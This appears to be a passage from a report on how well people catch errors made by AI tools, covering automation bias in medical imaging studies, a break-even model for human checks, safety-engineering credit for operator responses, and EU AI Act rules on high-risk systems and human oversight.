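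Loss of vigilance is a separate problem, and it gets worse as errors become rarer. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss a cancer when cancer is rarer among the images. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have the disease. The same effect should apply to people checking for AI mistakes, so a more accurate system may make fewer errors, but each may be harder to catch.

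Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Psychologists measure the pull of advice by dividing how far a person moved by how far the advice was from the person's first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist judges that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so she has given it a weight of 0.5. This is sensible if the AI's estimate is independent of hers and about as good, but it causes harm when the AI is badly wrong and she gives its estimate the usual weight.

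In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make estimates from 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after faulty AI advice.

Pesapane recommends that people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's so that they resist anchoring, but a study he led in Milan gives this only modest support. Six radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings that the researchers had shifted by one category in 30% of cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 when they saw it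 after making their own decision. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the first can include cases where the radiologist would have been wrong anyway. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI halved both rates, although the radiologists used them only in the last round, when they had had the most practice.

Time pressure can make people rely more on AI. When Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half the images, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors, though they didn't adopt wrong answers more often. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance, so the effect may depend on the task. Checking also takes effort that could go into the decision itself. Bainbridge described a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer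 added to their workload.

A person and an AI can make the same mistake because they look at the same data. For example, a shadow that resembles a tumour can fool both. In the British study, the median reader working without AI wrongly recalled for more tests 79% of the healthy women whom the tool had also flagged, though the researchers had deliberately selected many cases that the tool got wrong. To correct a shared error, the checker needs independent information, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy.

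### Where checking worked better

In Strasbourg, radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI tool or another radiologist. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Across AI and human first readings together, the reviewers corrected 213 of 446 errors (a detection rate of 48%) and wrongly overturned 68 of 1,314 correct readings (a false override rate of 5%). They corrected 49% of false alarms but only 38% of missed cancers. The tool's manufacturer was one of the institutions behind the study.

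Several conditions favoured these reviewers. The radiologists were more accurate than the AI (84.5% for the first readers, 74.0% for the tool), so the result fits the pattern in the Vaccaro review. The reviewers had also practised on ten sample cases and read a one-page summary of the tool's common failures. Some errors were also easy to recognise. The reviewers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. Even so, final decisions were less accurate after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the reviewers removed.

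Pathologists in a crossover trial did better still. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, the pathologist adopted the wrong answer and the case met the researchers' strict definition of harm. The Dratsch experiment counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, which explains part of the difference. Dratsch's team also chose which suggestions would be wrong, rather than relying on mistakes the tool made itself, as the lung trial did.

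The mix of cases explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. People who tend to follow an AI will do well on cases where it is nearly always right and badly on cases where it is often wrong. The British researchers chose cases so that the tool was wrong on 28 of 60. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms and distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with AI than without. Pesapane contrasts the British result with another 2026 study, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists in detecting cancer, and instead attributes the difference to the person reading.

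### From experiments to wards and control rooms

Hospitals cannot use any of these percentages as their expected detection rate. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in the Dratsch experiment, and half the women in the Milan study had cancer. The Milan researchers say their work shows that the bias exists and can change, but does not estimate how often it occurs in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, makes a similar point about Dratsch's figures because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

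People could catch AI errors more or less often at work than in studies. Frequent errors in a study may put participants on their guard, while a radiologist who has seen a thousand correct results in a row has little reason to suspect the next. But a hospital doctor may know the patient's history, can ask a colleague, and has more at stake than a volunteer.

Clinicians in live screening can also trust AI too little. In a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, an AI tool and two radiologists read each mammogram. The medical news outlet DOTmed reported that clinicians recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. They did this even though the tool identified cancer at a higher rate. Many of the AI's lone flags were surely false alarms, but some of those the clinicians rejected may have been cancers.

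These results are less certain to apply in control rooms, because the recent trials described above all tested clinicians, mostly on still images. Human-factors researchers have mainly linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, which is normal for grid operators and air traffic controllers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Operators have the advantage that they can test a switching plan in a simulation and often see within minutes whether it worked, while a radiologist may wait years to learn about a missed cancer. The same mechanisms probably apply in both settings, but a grid company will have to measure its operators' detection rate on their own equipment, with the errors its own system makes.

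## Calculating what a human check adds

The detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that operators catch, isn't enough to determine whether their check reduces errors. Operators also reject correct outputs, and a more accurate AI gives them more correct outputs to reject. A first estimate therefore needs the AI's error rate and the operators' false override rate as well as their detection rate.

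### The break-even error rate

Call the AI's error rate e, the detection rate d and the false override rate f. After the check, the remaining errors are the AI's mistakes that the person missed, e(1 − d), and the correct outputs that the person made wrong, (1 − e)f:

error rate after checking = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The check removes e × d errors and adds (1 − e) × f. It reduces errors only if it removes more than it adds, which works out as:

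e > f ÷ (d + f)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If a checker catches 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 1% of correct ones, the break-even rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.64%. The table shows this checker's effect on 10,000 outputs at different AI error rates.

| AI error rate | AI errors | Caught | Missed | Wrong overrides | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
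| 2% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 1.64% | 164 | 98 | 66 | 98 | 164 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 120 |

When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the check lowers the error rate only to 1.78%, but when the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the check raises it to about 1.2%. The AI error rate above which a check helps can be much higher than in this example. The Strasbourg radiologists, with a detection rate of 48% and a false override rate of 5%, would reduce errors only if the first reader were wrong in more than about 9% of cases.

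The formula assumes that the person replaces a wrong output with a right one, and that overriding a right output always leads to an error. But a grid operator who rejects a good switching plan and picks another good one does no harm, so the false override rate should count only changes that make the result worse.

The same numbers can be used to calculate how often a working checker should override the AI. At an AI error rate of 2%, the checker in the example would override 2.18% of outputs, or about 22 in every 1,000. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing it. But a normal override rate doesn't prove that the check works, since someone who overrode 22 outputs in every 1,000 at random would have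 the same rate and catch almost none of the errors.

### Weighting errors by harm

Counting errors treats a missed cancer and a needless second scan as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a wrong override. The check then reduces total harm if:

e > f ÷ (kd + f)

With k = 10, the break-even AI error rate falls from 1.64% to about 0.17%. At an AI error rate of 0.5%, the check still more than doubles the number of errors, but it reduces the harm. If a wrong override causes one unit of harm, the 50 AI errors in 10,000 unchecked outputs cause 500 units. With the check, the 20 missed errors cause 200 units and the 100 wrong overrides cause 100, for a total of 300.

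People may disagree about whether a missed error is ten or fifty times as bad as a wrong override, but they don't need an exact value of k to decide whether a check is worthwhile. They can calculate the smallest k that would justify it, which is (1 − e)f ÷ (ed). At an error rate of 0.5%, the check is justified if a missed error is at least about 3.3 times as bad as a wrong override. In some jobs k is less than one. For example, if an operator wrongly rejects an urgent switching action recommended by an AI tool, this may do more harm than most of the tool's own mistakes.

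A check also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example with financial briefs, in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, assuming the check finds every error. If it found only 60% of errors, the threshold would rise to 7.5%. A few minutes' work is negligible compared with a fatal error, but the time matters if it keeps the checker from another patient.

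### Why a better AI can make the same check harmful

When an AI system improves, its checker has fewer errors to catch but about as many correct outputs they could wrongly override. If a supplier cuts its tool's error rate from 2% to 0.5% and the hospital keeps the check in the example, the final error rate is 1.2%, compared with 0.5% without the check. However accurate the AI becomes, the final error rate can't fall below 1% with this check, because the person wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs.

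A hospital could lower the false override rate by asking a second person to confirm each override. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the break-even from 1.64% to 0.17%, the same reduction as counting one missed error as equal to ten wrong overrides. But the second person might also block some justified overrides, which would lower the detection rate.

Telling a checker to be stricter catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. The paper models a checker who weighs noisy evidence and objects when it passes a threshold. Being stricter means lowering that threshold, so catching more errors without spoiling more correct outputs, or spoiling fewer without missing more errors, takes better evidence or more skill.

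Suppose the checker in the example gets a second, independent source of evidence as good as everything she had before. By the paper's formula, she could catch 91% of errors instead of 60% while still wrongly overriding 1% of correct outputs. If the AI's error rate were 0.5%, her check would still raise it to about 1.04%. If she instead used the new evidence to avoid wrong overrides and still caught 60% of errors, her false override rate would fall to about 0.03% and the break-even error rate to about 0.06%. When the AI is already accurate, independent information may therefore be most valuable for confirming that an output is right.

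The detection rate may also fall as errors become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe's team in which searchers missed a target 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change (g = 0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

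Both rates therefore tend to fall together. Suppose the checker in the example becomes more reluctant to object and catches only 40% of errors. If she can tell right from wrong outputs as well as before, her false override rate falls to about 0.23%. At an AI error rate of 0.5%, the error rate after checking would be 0.53% instead of 1.2%, which is close to the rate without any check. If a missed error counts as ten wrong overrides, however, total harm would rise slightly, from 300 to 323 units per 10,000 outputs, because ten more AI errors would get through.

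These experiments may overstate how large the effect is in real jobs. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and few radiologists or grid operators get such feedback. Small studies also reported larger effects, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. On the other hand, professionals did no better than novices. Targets also appeared in 2% to 5% of images in most experiments, while some AI errors are far rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists, airport screeners and drivers also missed rare targets.

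The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven methods, and only one improved detection. In that method, people saw short bursts of images in which targets were common and got feedback on each answer. The bursts also increased false alarms, so a company that used them would need to measure the detection and false alarm rates again.

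### Alerts, base rates and staffing

A tool's error rate differs between the cases it flags and the cases it doesn't, so each group needs its own break-even test. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 10,000 cases, of which 0.5% are real problems. It flags 45 of the 50 real problems and about 498 harmless cases, so about 8% of its alerts are correct.

Checking the alerts is clearly worthwhile because 92% of them are wrong. The other 9,457 cases include only five that the tool missed, an error rate of about 0.05%. A checker with the rates in the example would find three of the five and wrongly flag about 95 harmless cases. Checking these cases is therefore justified only if missing one is at least about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of a missed cancer, but it is less likely to be true of a missed fault in a spare pump.

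A simulation of errors in American food-aid payments shows what reviewing unflagged cases can add. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) assumed that AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors it flagged. Under those assumptions, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 24 did by combining this with ordinary review. If reviewers corrected every flagged error, the numbers rose to 21 and 27.

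The number of alerts also affects how many people a control room needs. If 120 alerts arrive each hour and each takes 90 seconds to check, checking them takes three hours of work every hour. Three people could keep up only if they were busy all the time and the alerts arrived evenly. If the company wants its staff busy no more than 75% of the time, it needs four people.

With four people checking, the standard queueing formula predicts that about half of the alerts would wait, that the average wait would be 46 seconds, and that more than a third would wait longer than 30 seconds. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some checks take longer than others. If each alert needs an answer within two minutes, a wait of more than 30 seconds leaves less time than the 90 seconds an average check takes. A fifth person would cut the average wait to about 11 seconds. Keeping four posts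 filled day and night takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 19 people working 36 hours each, without allowing for holidays or illness.

A company that can't afford to have people check every alert should reduce the number of alerts or let the AI act on some of them automatically within fixed limits. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that operators should not get more alarms than they can act on. The AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work people will need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

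### How safety engineers credit a person's response

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots have long had to estimate how much safety a person adds. In layer-of-protection analysis, they estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed, called its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The inverse of the PFD is the risk reduction factor, so a safeguard that fails one time in ten reduces the risk by a factor of ten.

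Under British guidance, an operator's response to an ordinary alarm can be counted as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, published after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot, sets a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of no less than 0.1 for the whole alarm function, which includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or other device that makes the plant safe. Time pressure can justify a higher PFD. If a plant claims more than a tenfold reduction, the alarm falls under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, as HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also explains.

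IEC 61511 ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), which reproduces the 2003 edition of the standard, gives the bands for SIL 1 and above in this table.

| Safeguard | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's response to an ordinary alarm | 0.1 or more | Up to 10 |
| SIL 1 function, which may include an operator | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
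| SIL 2 function | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 function | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The fuel storage guidance does not allow SIL 2 or higher for any function that depends on an operator. HSE in effect explains why by saying it expects an operator to fail about one time in ten in a well-designed system, and one time in 100 at best. A SIL 2 function must fail less often than one time in 100, including failures of its equipment.

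Suppose a depot worker transfers fuel once a week and opens the wrong valve one time in 100. That creates a dangerous situation about every two years. With only an alarm and an operator to respond to it, an overflow would happen about once in 19 years. With only an automatic shut-off that has a PFD of 0.005, it would happen about once in 385 years. With both, it would happen about once in 3,800 years, provided that they fail independently.

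*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a conference paper, reports that some engineers give an operator's response no credit, while others claim a factor of more than ten.

A company shouldn't assume that human verification reduces AI errors by a factor of ten. In the break-even model, a check that detects a share d of the AI's own errors reduces them by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − d). A detection rate of 60% therefore gives a factor of only 2.5, and a factor of ten requires 90%. A person who checks an AI output also usually gets no signal that something is wrong, unlike an operator responding to an alarm. Under the guidance, the response to an alarm should be documented and well practised.

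Nuclear engineers estimate human failure in more detail. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), estimates errors in diagnosis and action separately. *SPAR-H*, an online reference page, gives starting probabilities of error of one in 100 for diagnosis and one in 1,000 for action. As Boring and Blackman explain, analysts multiply these by values for eight factors, such as stress and available time. For example, if stress doubled the chance of a wrong diagnosis and a poor display multiplied it by ten, the result would be 0.01 × 2 × 10, or one in five. According to NRC guidance, analysts then adjust for dependence, because a crew that has just made one mistake is more likely to make a related one.

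A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, may suit checks on AI better because it distinguishes five functions in which a person can fail: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. A radiologist who never sees a tumour and one who sees it but accepts the AI's verdict would fail at different points and need different remedies.

Neither method's starting figures come from people checking AI outputs. An engineer could borrow the structure, but should replace the figures with measurements.

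### Time available and time required

Nuclear plants compare the time available for a manual action with the time required. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007) is NRC guidance on making this comparison for fires.

A bare comparison of averages isn't enough, because some crews take longer than others. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives a formula for the probability that a crew doesn't respond in time:

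P = 1 − Φ[ln(T ÷ T½) ÷ σ]

T is the time window minus the time needed to carry out the action, T½ is the median response time, σ measures how much response times vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose the warning comes at once, the crew has 30 minutes, and the action takes ten. If the median crew decides in eight minutes and σ is 0.5, about 3% of crews will be too late. With a 20-minute window, the median crew would still have two minutes to spare, but about 33% of crews would be too late.

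Fuel depots set tank alarms low enough to give the operator time to respond. In an example from the fuel storage guidance, a tank fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the operator needs five minutes to stop the flow. In that time, 100 cubic metres can enter, raising the level by 20 centimetres. The designers therefore place the alarm 20 centimetres below the automatic shut-off level. If inexperienced staff needed 15 minutes, the gap would have to be 60 centimetres. An AI tool that warns of an overloaded power line also needs to give its slower operators enough time to respond.

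### Where the calculation can mislead

A single detection rate doesn't show which errors the person and the AI share. Suppose 30% of an AI tool's errors come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the checker's screen. If she catches none of those and 60% of the rest, her overall detection rate is 42%, and the break-even rises from 1.64% to 2.3%. A test with planted errors would overstate her detection rate if it left out sensor faults.

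The fuel storage guidance has a strict rule for one person checking another, and the same rule would make sense for a person checking AI. The engineer must explain in writing how the checker would succeed where the first person failed. If there is doubt, the check earns no credit. The guidance also warns that the first person may take less care because a checker will follow. That wouldn't happen to an AI tool, but its buyer might accept a weaker tool because a person will check its output.

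The AI's error rate is often the least certain of the three numbers. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.17%, a company would need about 1,800 verified outputs without an error. The result would apply only to the conditions in which the company collected those outputs. If a storm or a new scanner takes the tool outside its operating domain, the error rate could rise a hundredfold without warning, and a check that seemed useless on ordinary days might prevent most of the year's errors.

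IEC 61511 deals with similar uncertainty by limiting what engineers may assume. Under the 2003 edition, they may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless its makers built it to the standard. This limit would also prevent a plant from using one good year's record to claim that its AI controller almost never fails.

An average detection rate can also hide how well a checker catches the most harmful errors. Suppose an AI tool makes 200 errors, of which 199 would cause one unit of harm each and one would cause a blackout with 10,000 units of harm. A checker who catches 60% of the small errors but would never notice the large one prevents about 119 units. A checker who catches only 30% of the small errors but has a 60% chance of stopping the blackout prevents about 6,060 units on average. An organisation should therefore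 estimate the detection rate separately for its most dangerous errors. It will rarely see enough of these in normal work, so it will have to use simulations and drills.

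## Rules that apply across sectors

Neither the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act nor the main international guidance on AI in operational technology sets a minimum share of AI errors that a human check must catch. The Act requires companies to design certain systems so that people can oversee them, and to have someone competent do so. The guidance is more cautious about AI that controls physical equipment, but it is voluntary.

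The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and binds companies directly in every EU country. Its rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A company's obligations depend on whether its system is high-risk, whether the Act or a sector's own law governs it, and when those rules start to apply.

### Two routes to high-risk status

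An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must pass an assessment by an independent body. Annex I lists the relevant product laws. Many AI tools that read medical scans are covered by Article 6(1) because they are medical devices.

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The infrastructure entry covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another entry covers dispatching emergency services. Air traffic control and railways are not in the infrastructure entry, so an AI tool used in either can normally become high-risk only as part of a regulated product.

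A self-driving car's AI can be high-risk under the European Union's AI Act without having to meet the Act's human oversight requirements. Companies must meet the Act's own requirements for products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. Section B covers civil aviation, rail, motor vehicles and ships' equipment, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved machinery there too. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and the one on human oversight isn't among them. Lawmakers instead expect to write matching requirements into each sector's own rules.

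Both routes depend on what the system's provider intends it to do. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes that use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

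The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can also become the provider by changing the system's purpose. Suppose a water company uses a general language model to monitor its mains for dangerous pressure. If that use is high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties as well as its own, including the duty to make human oversight of the system possible.

### Safety components in infrastructure

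Under the definition as amended in July, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. It fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The European Union added that tools used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

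For infrastructure, the European Commission proposed a narrower test in its May draft. An AI system is high-risk only if all of these conditions hold:

- It directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against events that would injure people or damage property.
- Its use concerns the management or operation of one of the six kinds of infrastructure in Annex III.
- Its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has identified as critical under the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services.

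McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, because of the last condition, a system falls outside the infrastructure entry when the organisation using it is not a critical entity. A small local network might run the same software as the national grid company, with the same possible errors, and have no obligations under that entry. A critical entity doesn't have to reveal its status to suppliers, and can ask for a compliant system in its contract.

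The draft lists six safety functions. A system may detect dangerous situations, detect urgent maintenance needs, prevent harm, limit it, mitigate its consequences (for example, by triggering a safe stop), or supervise another system that does one of these things. Cyber security alone doesn't count as a safety function. The European Commission would also consider whether a separate backup could prevent the harm.

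The examples in the table come from the draft and from *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the European Commission's help desk for the Act.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes | Limits harm to road users |
| Spots heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | Helps prevent a collapse |
| Senses pressure in a water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
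| Predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns a grid control room of likely outages | No | One precaution among several; the operator acts |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | Can detect problems but not intervene |

Some of these distinctions are hard to follow. The European Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them so that an operator can check them. An assistant like GridOptions, which recommends remedies for overloaded lines, resembles both descriptions.

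The draft also gives the fact that traffic can flow without an optimisation tool as a reason to exclude the tool, yet it describes the bridge tool as high-risk although nobody needs it to manage the bridge. Recital 55 of the original Act makes the bridge example easier to defend, because it describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The fact that daily operation doesn't depend on a system should therefore not count against high-risk status.

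The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings has a more serious gap. It points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but it doesn't discuss missed warnings, which are more dangerous if operators have come to rely on the tool. Radiologists missed more cancers when an AI tool left them unmarked, and grid operators could likewise miss problems that a tool doesn't flag.

The amended definition creates a further problem for the draft. An AI system that switches lines only to reduce energy losses has no protective purpose, so it would fail the draft's test. But a wrong command could cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home, and the law covers components whose failure endangers health and safety. A company therefore can't rely on the draft to show that such a system falls outside the definition.

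The guidelines were still a draft in early September 2026, according to another of the European Commission's help-desk pages, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The page gave 23 July as the end of the consultation, a month later than the date McCann FitzGerald had reported.

### Why adding a person doesn't exempt a system

A provider can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if it does one of four limited jobs:

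- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The exemption isn't available under the product route or for any system that profiles individuals. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document that decision and register the system in an EU database.

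The EU AI Act's list of exemptions from high-risk status does not include human verification. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid that status just by requiring human involvement, because a person's presence doesn't change what the system is for. The person's role can still help show that the AI's own task is minor. For example, a system that gives general legal background to an official may count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does not, even if the official can reject the recommendation.

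For emergency calls, this probably means a provider could exempt a tool that only turns speech into text, but not one that ranks calls by urgency. Splitting the ranking tool into small modules wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influences the decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work in sequence.

The Article 6(3) exemption matters little for infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald reasons that a system which directly protects a power station or bridge does more than the minor tasks the exemption covers. In that sector, disputes will mostly be about whether a system is a safety component.

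### Article 14 clause by clause

The first four paragraphs of Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, apply to all high-risk systems except the Section B products. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose of this oversight, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.

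Paragraph 3 makes the amount of oversight depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider could build in a screen that shows which sensor readings are missing and specify that two operators must be on shift whenever the system runs.

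Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each clause to an AI tool for switching power lines.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | On a switching tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the tool has never been tested with two lines out of service |
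| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that operators tend to accept its plans |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Tell a forecast overload from a measured one |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject a plan, or restore the earlier switch positions |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Suspend the tool and return to conventional control |

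Clause (b) names automation bias and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, but it requires only awareness of the bias. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned how to evaluate a language model's output, and those who received flawed advice still did worse than those who received correct advice. A provider might comply by putting a warning in the manual, which would do little to raise the detection rate.

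The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 could mean, on a stricter reading, that a provider must show that overseers actually catch errors. No court has ruled on this because the article doesn't yet apply.

Clause (e) needs some care in infrastructure because a power grid, unlike a factory robot, has to keep running when its AI tool stops. The safe state is then a working fallback that staff must be able to use.

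### Whether the Act requires approval of each decision

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the EU AI Act requires people to verify individual outputs. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

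For every other high-risk system, the Act requires that a person can override or stop the system. Human supervision can satisfy this requirement. In Baum and Laux's terms, the two-person rule is a gate, while clauses (d) and (e) call for a switch. Since lawmakers included a gate in the two-person rule, they probably left it out elsewhere deliberately. An AI system that adjusts power stations every few seconds could therefore comply if a trained operator watches it and can suspend it.

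Article 14(3) ties oversight to risk, and a right to reverse an output does not help when the effect is irreversible. If an AI system could switch on a power line while a crew is working on it, supervision alone would be hard to defend as proportionate. A company could reasonably conclude that Article 14 requires human approval before that action, even though no clause explicitly requires it.

### The deployer's duties

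Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior operator who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation arguably lacks the authority, and one who watches six systems at once may lack the support.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell workers before it introduces a high-risk system at their workplace. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. Six months may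 be too short to measure how well operators catch rare errors, since a company might see only one or two in that time.

Article 26 does not require the deployer to measure a detection rate or a false override rate. A company could train its staff, write their authority into their job descriptions and keep every log without finding out whether those staff ever catch a mistake.

Article 4 sets a separate training duty for all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Lawmakers weakened it in 2026. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union now requires measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and states that companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For people who oversee high-risk systems, the competence requirement in Article 26 therefore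 matters more than Article 4.

### Dates, older systems and the missing standard

The European Union has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. The date they apply moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those that follow the product route.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the EU AI Act won't cover infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union also clarified that the exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than to each unit, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones afterwards. A buyer in 2029 could therefore install a new system that never had to meet Article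 14. Buyers who want the Article 14 features can require them in the contract.

The Act's wording is general, and companies are supposed to get the technical detail from harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards are late, which the EU gave as one reason for postponing the rules. Until the standard is ready, each provider has to decide what "effectively" overseeing a system involves, and defend that decision if an authority asks.

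### Voluntary guidance on operational technology

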